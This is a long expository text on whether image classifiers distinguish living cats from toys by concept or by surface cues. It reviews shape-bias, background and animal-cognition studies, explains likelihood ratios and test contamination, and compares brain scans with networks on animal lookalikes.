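The result changed when the researchers trained networks on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50, the kind of network later tested on toy animals, had a shape bias of 81% after this training. BagNets with the smallest patches reached only 10.0% accuracy on the repainted pictures even after training on them, which suggests that the repainting had removed most of the useful local evidence.

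Also in 2018, Baker, Lu and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects and showed them to VGG-19, another network trained on ImageNet (*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*). The network gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals.

Two networks were shown photographs of 20 glass figurines, and neither network's first answer was right for any of them. A glass goose was labelled "web site" and a glass otter "oxygen mask", while a glass elephant and a glass tiger were both labelled "Egyptian cat".

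Baker and colleagues were studying shape, so they counted "otter" as the right answer for a glass otter figurine. In the cat-or-toy task, answering "cat" for a stuffed cat would be a mistake. A cat and its stuffed copy have much the same shape, so a network with a perfectly human shape bias could still call every toy a cat. Shape is also a surface cue, and for this task it is probably less useful than texture.

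In a final experiment, Baker and colleagues altered six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised. When they rearranged the parts, the network still had the right label among its top five for five of the six, whereas people who looked for one second named only 23% of them. When they gave the outlines saw-toothed edges instead, the network recognised none and people named 92%. They concluded that the network uses short pieces of contour but not the arrangement of the whole. Six pictures is a very small sample, but the reversal between people and network is hard to attribute to chance. They add that a network may hold information about a cue without its output reflecting it, because other cues outweigh it.

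### The dispute over texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the earlier conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the "texture" in the conflict images also includes colour and pieces of contour, and that it has an unfair advantage because it covers the background as well as the object. They also object that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons showing each category's outline, which may have nudged them towards shape.

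They weakened one cue at a time, instead of making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy kept in each case.

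| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, not texture. However, their two treatments differed greatly in strength. They measured a filter with nearly the same settings as the one used in the comparison and found that it left about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape signal. A weaker treatment should do less damage, so the comparison can't establish which cue matters more. They acknowledge that their treatments reduce cues without eliminating them, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the tiles.

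Their criticism of the conflict images has held up better. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture only from the background raises a network's shape bias, although the object's shape stays the same. The increase was about as large as that from training on repainted images.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagree about which texture a conflict image contains. When ImageNet networks could choose among all 1,000 labels, they gave the shape's label for 4% of the images and the texture's label for 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. Shape bias depends only on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that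 recognises 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert's method doesn't fully account for low-level texture.

Basic ImageNet networks therefore very likely depend much more than people do on small-scale detail, but it is still unsettled how much of that detail is texture and how much is local contour. The distinction matters less for telling cats from toys, because a line of stitching is a local contour, plush is a texture, and a classifier that used either would fit the pattern-matching interpretation.

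Models trained with language come closer to people. In the table above, CLIP nearly matches the human figures on every treatment. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) used the older conflict images and reports shape biases between about 53% and 74% for most vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved one model's score between 49% and 72%. Because the pictures stayed the same, the model must have had access to both shape and texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a shift from texture towards shape on a small set of conflict images when language guides the training of an image network. All these scores share the weaknesses of the conflict method, and a better match to human shape use doesn't show that a model has an internal state that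 represents whether something is alive.

Language also supplies surface cues. *From What to How* (2025) finds that CLIP resists accidental visual correlations better than ordinary linear classifiers do, but handles ambiguous names and text in images much worse. Both weaknesses could matter for toy cats, which are also called "cats" and often have printed tags.

### Backgrounds

Relying on the background is a particularly clear case of using a surface cue, because the background isn't part of the animal. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi measured this reliance in CLIP in *Concept Regions Matter* (2025). Their method groups similar patches of a picture into regions, blocks one region at a time, and records how much the match between picture and label weakens. They used it to sort CLIP's errors by whether the decisive regions were on the object or in the background.

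Backgrounds accounted for only 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet and 6.7% of those on CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs meant to reveal dependence on backgrounds. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, were far more common. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports this with evidence that, for two CLIP models, removing the background hardly changed the accuracy gap between the easy and hard halves of CounterAnimals.

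But Agarwal and colleagues also placed objects from 33 categories in front of 20 backgrounds each, which gave 33,000 pictures. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 percentage points on average. It barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. An image-editing model made the pictures, so part of the drop may come from damage to the objects themselves.

The two results are compatible because the background in ordinary photographs usually points to the right answer, so relying on it seldom causes an error. Background cues can also produce correct answers, as when CLIP recognised a water ouzel, a river bird, by the water around it. White shop backgrounds behind the toys would help a cat-or-toy classifier in the same way.

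Newer models that answer questions about pictures also rely on context. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. They kept the pictures and correct answers but changed the object so that the scene suggested the wrong answer. For a picture of a baseball field, "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" became a question about a vehicle, which was also in the picture. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) fell from 100 to 60.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. Three other models fell from 96 or more to about 58.

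Changing the object may also have made it smaller or harder to see, and 50 questions is a small sample. On a larger set of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6. Size can't explain all the errors, because the model found only 84.3% of the large objects that were present, compared with 94.3% on an older test in which objects suited their scenes. When Li and colleagues trained a different model on 600 questions of the new kind, its score rose from 79.6 to 82.8, so training reduced the reliance on context but did not eliminate it.

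Ross, Bordes and colleagues (2025) found in *What's in Common?* that models more often reported objects that weren't there when the scene contained similar ones. They suggest that the models may be relying on which objects appeared together in training.

### When the cue is a sign of life

People also use cues, like the vet who judges from a photograph. The review of shortcut learning notes that people recognise objects faster in expected settings, and in Burgert's experiment they lost about a quarter of their accuracy when the shuffling disrupted local shape. Baker and colleagues remark that a network's sensitivity to texture or colour may be a valid use of its training. If texture separates the categories in the training photographs, it is not a mistake for a network to use texture to classify them.

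A cue's reliability depends on why it correlates with the label. Toys appear on white backgrounds because shops photograph them that way, but that practice could change. A cat's eyes are wet because living tissue keeps them wet, and that will remain true in new photographs. A shortcut is a rule that fails when conditions change. A classifier that relied on wet eyes might never fail that way, so it would be wrong to call its rule a shortcut.

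Even so, a reliable cue to life is not the same as a state that represents a living cat. Suppose one picture shows a cat in a knitted jumper with visible seams, and another shows an otherwise lifelike toy with visible seams on its belly. In both pictures, the seams point to "toy" and the other four cues point to "living cat". Any rule that receives only these five results must give both pictures the same answer, so it gets one of them wrong, whatever weights it uses. A person can get both right by noticing that the jumper's seams join pieces of a garment, while the toy's seams join pieces of its body.

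A defender of the pattern-matching interpretation can add a sixth cue, "seam on the body itself", and the rule then works. The rule can be repaired in the same way for any example that someone has already thought of. The example becomes informative if the model had no dressed cats in its training data and still classifies the cat in the jumper correctly, though how much one success shows depends on the design of the test.

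An experimenter could run a similar comparison with wet eyes, showing the model a picture of an obvious plush toy with convincing wet eyes painted on and a picture of a cat asleep with its eyes shut. A model that used wet eyes as evidence of a living animal should still call the first a toy because of its plush body, and the second a living cat because of its fur and posture. If it instead answers "living cat" for the painted toy and "toy" for the sleeping cat, it has learned to detect wet eyes.

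## What does success on unseen cases show?

An *unseen case* is a test item not used in training, such as the cat in the knitted jumper if the model's training data contain no dressed cats. This definition is loose enough to cover both a second snapshot of a cat from the training set, taken a moment after the first, and a plush rabbit shown to a model that has only processed cats. A correct answer shows much less for the snapshot than for the rabbit, so a claim about unseen cases is incomplete without a description of how they differ from the training items.

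Psychologists studied this problem long before image classifiers were accurate. They trained pigeons, monkeys and rats to sort pictures, then had to work out what the animals had learned.

### New photographs of the same things

Pigeons can sort hundreds of pictures by memory alone. Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005) describe a 1984 experiment in which Vaughan and Greene showed that pigeons could separate 160 "positive" pictures from 160 "negative" ones. The researchers had assigned the pictures to the groups at random, so the birds could not use a picture's subject to work out its group.

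In *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, Cook's team trained two pigeons to make a right or left response to each picture in a pool that grew by 20 or 30 pictures at a time, over more than 700 sessions. One bird finished at 73% accuracy. If it guessed whenever it did not remember a picture, it remembered about 46% of the pictures and guessed correctly on half of the other 54%.

A neural network with millions of parameters has enough capacity to memorise photographs of cats and toys. A network that has only memorised them will fail on new photographs, but one that also compares each new photograph with the most similar one it has stored can succeed.

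The best-known success with new photographs dates from 1964, when Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to peck a key only when a picture contained people. Pecking brought food only for those pictures, according to the blog post *conceptualization in pigeons evolution* (2016). Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976) report that the birds learned rapidly and well, and also responded differently to pictures with and without people when seeing them for the first time. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) note that pigeons have since learned categories such as flowers, cars, chairs, dogs and cats, and have extended them to new examples.

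The birds had evidently picked up something that pictures of people have in common, but not necessarily the people themselves. *Avian Visual Cognition* reports that pigeons may often sort pictures by specific details unrelated to the concept. Herbranson (2017) sees this as a drawback of realistic photographs, which capture the complexity of natural categories but leave it unclear what a successful animal has learned.

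D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, applied a stricter standard by counting only a monkey's response to a slide on its first appearance, because a slide that has already earned a reward has become a training item. After experience with 20 to 100 examples, all seven monkeys could tell new slides with people from new slides without them. Three also did well on a different collection, so the result did not depend on one set of slides. However, the monkeys' errors suggested that a simple cue, rather than a concept of a person, might explain part of their success.

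Guessing also inflates scores on two-way tests. In an example from Jensen and Altschul, an animal that recognises only 40% of the pictures and guesses the rest will score 70%. Their simulation shows the same effect. After they retrained its simple program on 102 categories, the program still scored 72%, helped by guessing, in two-picture tests on the categories it handled worst. They add that transfer to new pictures does not guard against a rule tailored to one pair of categories, because that fault comes from the training.

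*Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli in rhesus macaques* (Altschul, Jensen and Terrace, 2017) describes a task in which a monkey saw four pictures at once, each from a different category, and earned a reward only by touching all four in a fixed order. With 24 possible orders, random touching would succeed about 4% of the time. Nearly every trial used new pictures. Three monkeys learned the task with photographs of birds, cats, flowers and people.

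Success on unseen photographs could still depend on a simple cue. Altschul and colleagues point out that an "eye detector" could have separated most of the cats from the flowers, cars and chairs in an earlier experiment with pigeons. They therefore trained four more monkeys on fragments of paintings by Dalí, Gérôme, Monet and Van Gogh, each between 1% and 2% of a painting, too little to identify its subject clearly. Both groups of monkeys did substantially better than chance or feature-driven learning alone would predict.

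The paintings are the more instructive half of this experiment for the cat classifier. A monkey can learn a painter's style entirely from how the canvas looks, without any idea of a painter. These monkeys passed a much harder test than telling cats from toys, but a sufficiently rich visual rule would still explain their success. Altschul and colleagues take the result as evidence of an abstract representation of each category, but allow that one could also call it sophisticated statistical learning.

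Their design would be easy to adapt. An experimenter could show a model a living cat, a plush cat, a living dog and a plush dog, and count the trial as a success only if the model matched all four to the right labels.

### New types, new animals and misleading cues

Suppose the training set contains three breeds of cat and forty designs of plush cat. A model could store a rough template for each type and compare new photographs with the templates. It would do well on new photographs of these breeds and designs without having learned anything that applies to others.

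To rule out memorised types, the experimenter has to divide the collection by type. This means keeping all the pictures of Siamese cats in one set, either training or test, and doing the same for all the pictures of a given toy. Toys need more care than cats because a factory makes thousands of copies of one design. Photographs of two copies can be as alike as two photographs of one toy, so a random split puts practically the same object in both sets.

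A model that succeeds on new breeds and new toy designs may still rely on any cue that cats in general, or toys in general, share. Some of these cues belong only to cats, such as slit pupils and the set of the ears. Testing the model on living and plush rabbits rules these out, though the model has only two outputs, so the experimenter has to read "living cat" as "living" in this test. A model that passes may have learned something about life, or only to recognise plush and stitching, which toy rabbits share with toy cats. Other tests check whether a direction in an embedding that separates real things from lookalikes also works for new categories. Their results are ambiguous in the same way.

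A failure on rabbits is hard to hold against the model, because a state that stands for living cats should stay off for them.

New types and new animals can have all the familiar cues. A Maine Coon photographed at home has fur, wet eyes, no seams and a domestic background, just like the cats in the training set. Only cue-conflict cases rule out reliance on such cues, and they do so only for the cues the experimenter has reversed. A plush cat with glass eyes and hidden seams may still be photographed on a white background, which a classifier could use to identify it as a toy.

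### Cases that separate the two interpretations

The following table compares the semantic interpretation with one version of the pattern-matching interpretation, the majority vote of texture, seams, eyes, posture and background.

| Picture | Semantic interpretation | Five-cue vote | Can the picture settle the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic plush cat with long fur, hidden seams and glass eyes | Toy | Living cat, because three cues mislead | Usually, from the way the limbs hang |
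| Hairless cat at home | Living cat | Living cat, because only texture might mislead | Yes |
| Taxidermied cat standing in a living room | Not a living cat | Living cat, because the fur is real and the seams are hidden | Often not |
| Robot cat with fur, standing on a carpet | Not a living cat | Probably living cat, from posture, background and hidden seams | Often not, because a still picture shows no movement |
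| Cat asleep among toys on a shelf | Living cat | Toy, because of the shut eyes, limp body and shelf | Usually, from the fur and the folds of the body |
| Cat that died an hour ago, curled up on a sofa | No firm prediction | Living cat | No |

The hairless cat is one of the weaker tests. It would fool a model that relied mainly on fur, but the five-cue vote loses at most one cue and still gets the right answer. Success on hairless cats therefore doesn't distinguish that vote from the semantic interpretation.

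A taxidermied cat is neither alive nor a stuffed toy, so neither of the classifier's labels fits. The experimenter has to add an answer such as "neither", or ask only whether the animal is alive. The setting also matters because museums put mounted animals on wooden plinths. A model that had learned to associate plinths with dead animals would answer correctly without using anything about the cat.

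A correct answer shows nothing when the picture contains too little evidence to support it, and can even be a warning sign. Suppose a model reliably separates photographs of dead cats from those of sleeping ones, although vets given the same photographs can only guess. The model might have detected a subtle sign of death that the vets missed, but it is at least as likely to have detected a difference in how people took the two sets of photographs, such as the lighting in a clinic. Before using a set of difficult cases, an experimenter should therefore ask people to sort the photographs without any other information, and exclude those they sort no better than chance.

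### How much a success is worth

Some critics argue that because people readily see minds in machines, a machine's behaviour, even when successful, is no evidence of a general cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, objects that this rule, stated in terms of probability, absurdly implies that failing a test is evidence that the machine has the feature that would give a theoretical reason to expect the ability.

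The rule is also incoherent if failures can lower our confidence but successes can never raise it. Our confidence before a test has to equal the average of what it would be after a success and after a failure, weighted by how likely we think each is. So if a failure would lower it, a success must raise it, though perhaps only slightly.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how much. Write $H_s$ for the semantic interpretation, $H_p$ for a particular rival and $E$ for the test results. Then

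$$\frac{P(H_s\mid E)}{P(H_p\mid E)} = \frac{P(H_s)}{P(H_p)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_s)}{P(E\mid H_p)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable each interpretation made the results, and it multiplies whatever odds we started with.

Take the five-cue vote as the rival. It gets 94.2% of ordinary new photographs right. The semantic interpretation does not supply a figure of its own, because a model can represent living cats and still make mistakes, so we have to assume one. With 95%, ten successes in a row give

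$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.942}\right)^{10}\approx 1.09$$

Ten correct answers on ordinary photographs therefore favour the semantic interpretation by about 1.09 to 1, which is almost nothing.

Now use ten realistic toys that reverse texture, seams and eyes. The five-cue vote gets only 34.6% of these right. If we assume 90% for the semantic interpretation, to allow for the harder pictures, ten successes give

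$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.346}\right)^{10}\approx 14{,}000$$

Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the five-cue vote should now favour the semantic interpretation by about 14 to 1. Nine successes and one failure would still give a likelihood ratio of about 835 to 1 in favour of the semantic interpretation.

The figure of 14,000 applies only to the five-cue vote, and few people would defend that exact rule once it had failed. Suppose the model has learned some further cues, such as the way fur parts at the joints, and this richer rule gets 85% of the same realistic toys right. The ratio against it is $(0.90/0.85)^{10}$, or about 1.8 to 1, so the ten successes are only weak evidence against it. To test the richer rule, the experimenter needs new pictures that reverse the further cues as well.

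The calculation also multiplies ten ratios of 2.6, which is valid only if the trials are independent. Ten photographs of one glass-eyed toy are not independent trials. If some peculiarity of the toy shows that it is not a cat in one photograph, it probably does so in all ten, and together they then provide only as much evidence as a single trial, about 2.6 to 1. Ten toys of one brand may be little better if they all have the same stitching. A small set of very different cases can therefore be stronger evidence than a large set of similar ones.

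### What errors add

A good explanation of a model's performance has to account for which pictures it got wrong as well as its score, because the list of errors contains much more information than a single number. D'Amato and Van Sant's monkeys passed the test on new slides, but their mistakes cast doubt on the explanation for their success.

An experiment with rats and people used errors in this way. The subjects had to choose between two computer-drawn objects on a touchscreen. The correct one had a concave body and three spheres in a horizontal row, while the other had a convex body and spheres on a diagonal. After training, the researchers rotated, moved or resized the objects, or lit them from other directions. They rewarded the rats on a random 80% of trials with new images, so that the rats could not learn the right answers during the test.

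People and rats both generalised to unseen cases. Over nine tests, the 45 people averaged 94.3% and the 11 rats 62.3%, where guessing gives 50%. But the two species found different pairs of images difficult. The correlation between their accuracies on each pair was only 0.18. Noise in the answers would have limited the correlation to about 0.60 even if rats and people had done the task in the same way, so noise explains only part of why it was low.

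Two of the nine tests show more directly how the strategies differed. The researchers used AlexNet, an image network, to select pairs that its early layers could separate and its later layers could not, and pairs for which the reverse was true. Early layers respond to simple visual features and later layers to more complex ones. Rats scored 64.8% on the pairs that suited the early layers and 56.5% on those that suited the later layers, whereas people did better on the latter. The rats' accuracy also varied with brightness and pixel similarity, while the people's hardly did.

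Brightness can't be the whole explanation, because the rats stayed above chance during training even when the usual difference in brightness was reversed. No layer of AlexNet predicted their choices well either. The researchers could show that the rats' strategy was simpler than the people's, but they could not describe it. Similarly, a cat classifier could succeed on the same cases as people without using the same strategy.

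Shared errors can also be evidence that two systems recognize objects in similar ways. Rajalingham (2015) found that people and rhesus monkeys tended to confuse the same pairs of objects. Simple models based on pixels, or on the retina and the first visual area of the brain, did not reproduce this pattern. The experiment compared two monkeys with 638 adults, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Study Validates Monkey Model of Visual Perception* (2015).

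Rajalingham concluded that the results fit a neural representation of shape that both species share. But a computer vision system of the time made the same pattern of errors, so that pattern did not distinguish brains from machines. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave monkeys, people and deep networks a series of such tests and found both similarities and differences in how they sorted objects (*A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*).

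Errors are most useful when they share a feature. Suppose a model misclassifies 30 toys out of 1,000. If 28 of those 30 have glass eyes, and only 50 of the 1,000 do, the eyes are very probably affecting the model's answers. The experimenter can check by photographing the same toys again with button eyes. If the errors disappear, the eyes caused them. If the 30 toys had nothing obvious in common, the model would still score 97% on the toys, but the experimenter would have no obvious feature to test.

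### Why failures are ambiguous too

A failure on a cue-conflict case does not by itself prove that the model only matches patterns. The psychologist Gary Marcus, whom Rushing discusses, makes a similar inference from failure about a system that learned to play the video game Breakout. A widely circulated video claimed that the system had realised the best tactic was to dig a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replied that it had no understanding of tunnels or walls, because systems of this kind often fail when someone makes minor changes to the game.

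Such failures show that the system learned something narrower than was claimed in the video. They are weaker evidence that it represented nothing about walls, because a system can fail for other reasons. Rushing mentions programs that play Go at a superhuman level but still lose to opponents who exploit a basic gap in their play. It would be odd to say that such a program knows nothing about Go, or that it understands the game completely.

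Animal experiments show that success can depend heavily on the training method. In one experiment, pigeons failed to learn in 49 sessions whether a dot lay inside or outside a closed curve. The researchers then filled the curves with bright red, then a darker red, and finally black that matched the surroundings. After this training, the birds could sort new curves and dots to a limited extent. If the researchers had stopped after the 49th session, they might have concluded that pigeons cannot learn the distinction.

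A classifier could fail on the cat in a jumper for several reasons that have little to do with whether it represents living cats. The jumper might cover most of the cat. The picture might be so unlike the training photographs that the early layers process it badly. In a vision-language model, the ambiguity of the word "cat" might cause the failure.

The model might instead have a state for living cats but give more weight to fabric in its final layer. The failure would then be evidence against the semantic interpretation, but it wouldn't show that the state doesn't exist.

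Paired photographs remove some of this uncertainty. The experimenter photographs a cat twice in the same position, with and without the jumper, and does the same with a toy. If the model recognises the bare cat but calls the dressed one a toy, the jumper caused the change. If it also fails on the bare cat, the jumper did not cause the error. Repeating the test with a plain blanket over the same parts of the body shows whether the model was responding to the knitted fabric or to the cat's body being hidden.

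### When is a case really unseen?

An experimenter who trains a small classifier chooses the training photographs and can check whether a test photograph is among them. But OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million captioned pictures from the web and has not released them, so an outside researcher can't search them for a particular cat. The presence of test items, or something close to them, in the training data is called *contamination*.

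A test set can be contaminated to different degrees. The training data may contain the exact file, which is a serious possibility for any test set that was already online. It may contain a cropped or resized copy, as when many shops use the manufacturer's picture of one toy, or other photographs of the same toy design. It almost certainly contains hairless cats, taxidermied cats and robot cats, often with captions that identify them. These types are revealing tests for a classifier trained on ordinary cats and toys, but CLIP may already have learned them by name.

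Even partial contamination greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose a model has memorised half of the realistic toys in a test and gets those right every time. The five-cue vote then scores 67.3% overall instead of 34.6%. A model that fits the semantic interpretation would gain as well, going from 90% to 95%. Ten successes now give

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.673}\right)^{10}\approx 31$$

The ratio has fallen from about 14,000 to about 31, and nothing in the ten correct answers would reveal the difference.

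The simplest precaution is to take new photographs after the model's training has ended and keep them offline until the test. This keeps exact and near copies out of the training data, but a new photograph of a popular toy still shows an old design. Sewing a toy for the experiment allows the design to be new too. The training data will probably still include similar materials, so the maker should choose unusual ones.

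Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy on an older public test set with its accuracy on new photographs of similar objects. A large drop suggests that memory helped on the older set, but the new photographs may just be harder. To check this, researchers should also test people, or a model whose training data they know, on both sets. If those scores stay level while the first model's score drops, memory becomes the more likely explanation.

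The surest way to test a model on unseen cases is for researchers to train it on a collection they control, leaving out every picture of, say, hairless cats. They then know exactly how the test differs from the training data, but the result may not apply to other models. If a network trained on 100,000 photographs fails on hairless cats, we learn little about how CLIP recognises them, or whether it could have done so if it had been trained without captions.

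## Do networks represent toy animals as people do?

Two systems can both label a plush cat "toy" but differ in what else they treat as similar to it. One might place it close to living cats but slightly apart from them, while the other might place it among cushions and slippers. Neuroscientists have compared how people and networks represent such objects, using pictures of objects that look like animals. A system has an *animal bias* if it represents these lookalikes as closer to animals, and an *object bias* if it represents them as closer to ordinary objects. Neither bias is an error in itself, because a plush cat looks like a cat and is also an object.

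### A cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug

In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (2019), Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues assembled nine sets of three matched pictures. Each set contained an animal, an ordinary object and a lookalike that combined the two, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The cow-shaped mug has the size and use of the mug but also has animal features like the cow's.

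Sixteen people provided usable brain scans. Each saw every picture 48 times in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. Participants also arranged the 27 pictures on a screen, placing similar ones close together by their own criteria. The researchers ran the same pictures through VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, two networks trained on ImageNet. About 40% of ImageNet's 1,000 labels are animals, but the training data didn't identify which ones.

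Brain activity, positions on a screen and network outputs come in different units, so the researchers compared which pairs of pictures each system treated as alike. For a network or a brain region, the dissimilarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j)$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the list of numbers that the system produces for picture $i$, and $r$ is the correlation between two lists. For a network, the list is the activity of its last layer. For a brain region, it is the activity at each measured point. The dissimilarity is 0 when the two lists rise and fall together and 1 when they are unrelated. For people's arrangements, distance on the screen takes the place of this formula.

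Twenty-seven pictures make 351 pairs, and a system's *similarity matrix* is the table of dissimilarities for all of them. Two systems have similar matrices if the pairs that are very dissimilar in one are also very dissimilar in the other. A correlation across the pairs can measure this.

The researchers also correlated each matrix with two ideal patterns. The object-bias pattern groups lookalikes with ordinary objects, separate from animals, while the animal-bias pattern groups them with animals, separate from ordinary objects. Both patterns give a pair the value 0 if its members belong to the same group and 1 if they don't.

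The patterns agree that animals differ from ordinary objects, but this overlap is small enough to keep them nearly independent. Each pattern gives the value 1 to 162 pairs, and 81 of those pairs are the same in both. Their correlation is therefore

$$\frac{351\times 81 - 162\times 162}{162\times 189}\approx 0.07$$

A system could match either pattern without matching the other. If it placed every lookalike exactly halfway between animals and ordinary objects, it would correlate equally with both patterns, at about 0.73.

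### Judgements, networks and visual cortex

The networks had a clear object bias. People's arrangements reflected both patterns but matched the object-bias pattern better:

| | Object-bias pattern | Animal-bias pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |

The networks captured some animal resemblance. Their match with the animal-bias pattern rose to about 0.20 in a layer near the end, then fell back to zero in the last layer. The last layer produces the scores for the 1,000 labels, which may be why it loses a resemblance that doesn't help to choose between them.

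The brain scans showed the opposite bias. Bracci and colleagues examined ventral occipitotemporal cortex, an area towards the back and underside of the brain important for recognising objects. Activity in both the rear and front parts of this area matched the animal-bias pattern significantly better than the object-bias pattern. Activity in primary visual cortex, which processes simpler features, matched neither.

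High-level visual cortex grouped the cow mug with the cow in both of the participants' tasks, with no measurable difference between them. In some runs participants answered "does this image depict a living animal?", for which the cow mug has the same answer as the mug, and in others "does this image look like an animal?", for which it has the same answer as the cow.

It also carried little information about what kind of object a lookalike was. In the front part, activity for the duck-shaped kettle was more similar to activity for the duck than for other animals, but not measurably more similar to activity for the ordinary kettle than for other objects. The networks matched lookalikes to both the right animal and the right object. However, lookalikes resembled their matching objects even in raw pixels, so a network could have matched the two kettles partly on that basis.

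The front part of high-level visual cortex still separated animals from lookalikes by a small but significant amount. A classifier trained on brain activity for eight of the nine sets could also tell apart the animal, lookalike and ordinary object in the remaining set better than chance.

### The first tenth of a second

An fMRI scan averages brain activity over seconds, so it can't show whether the animal bias appears at once or builds up gradually. A gradual build-up would suggest *recurrent processing*, in which later stages send signals back to earlier ones. VGG-19 and GoogLeNet only pass signals forwards, so they could not develop a bias that depended on feedback.

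Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) measured the timing in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*. They showed the same 27 pictures to 30 people while recording from 128 electrodes on the scalp. For each moment after a picture appeared, they trained a simple classifier to use the electrical signals to distinguish two of the three categories, then tested it on recordings they had held back. Low accuracy means the two categories produced similar signals.

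The classifier's accuracy at separating animals from ordinary objects first peaked after 104 milliseconds. Its accuracy at separating lookalikes from ordinary objects peaked at almost the same level after 108 milliseconds. Separating lookalikes from animals was much harder for most of the period from 80 to 272 milliseconds. In later signals, the lookalikes were roughly midway between animals and ordinary objects, and the participants' task had some effect only then.

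Peak accuracy was only about 57% (guessing gives 50%) because signals from single trials are noisy. The evidence for an early animal bias is the difference between the comparisons, which appeared in both tasks.

Participants had little trouble saying whether a picture showed a living animal. They were correct for 93.4% of the lookalikes, 95.4% of the animals and 97.1% of the ordinary objects. They took 707 milliseconds on average to respond to a lookalike, only 8 milliseconds longer than for the other pictures. These figures cover the 71% of trials in which the program recorded an answer. Participants therefore usually reported correctly that a lookalike was not alive, even though their brain signals had strongly resembled the response to an animal.

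Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in the first forward pass of visual processing, so the networks' lack of feedback doesn't explain why they don't show it. How people reach the right answer is less clear. Bracci's team searched the whole brain for regions that matched the object-bias pattern better than the animal-bias pattern and found none.

### Which training produces an animal bias?

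In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tried to give networks the bias found in the brain scans. They mainly used AlexNet, an eight-layer network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Their 99 test pictures were of 33 animals, 33 lookalikes and 33 ordinary objects, and included the 27 from the earlier study. None of them appeared in the networks' additional training.

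They started from an AlexNet already trained on ImageNet and made four new versions by retraining only its last two layers. Two versions learned from lookalikes, which were labelled as animals for one and as objects for the other. A third learned to separate animals from objects without any lookalikes, and the fourth learned to separate faces, bodies and objects.

The researchers also tested four networks that differed in other ways. One was trained on stylised pictures that reduce texture bias, and another on Ecoset, an image collection whose categories better reflect everyday life. The third was an AlexNet with added feedback connections, and the fourth was the image encoder of CLIP.

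The table gives each network's correlations with the two ideal patterns and its average distances from lookalikes to the other categories. The researchers divided each distance by the network's overall average, so a distance of 1 is average for that network.

| Training | Object-bias pattern | Animal-bias pattern | Lookalikes to animals | Lookalikes to objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
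| Lookalikes as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 1.47 |
| Lookalikes as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 | 1.70 | 0.37 |
| Animals against objects, no lookalikes | 0.53 | 0.03 | 1.62 | 0.38 |
| Faces, bodies and objects | 0.48 | 0.01 | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.07 | 1.17 | 0.81 |
| Ecoset | 0.56 | 0.09 | 1.15 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, with feedback | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| CLIP | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

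Only the network explicitly trained to label lookalikes as animals developed an animal bias. Duyck and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem unsurprising, but point out that the network had to generalize to new pictures. It also matched the front part of high-level visual cortex better than the others did, though still weakly. Its correlation was 0.18, against 0.11 for the network trained to label lookalikes as objects and 0.08 for the original ImageNet network.

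The researchers suggest that people may acquire the bias in a similar way, because infants often encounter toy animals before real ones. The results fit an evolutionary explanation equally well, since mistaking a bush for a lion was less dangerous for our ancestors than failing to recognize a real lion. Tests on infants of different ages, or on other primates, could help distinguish between the two explanations.

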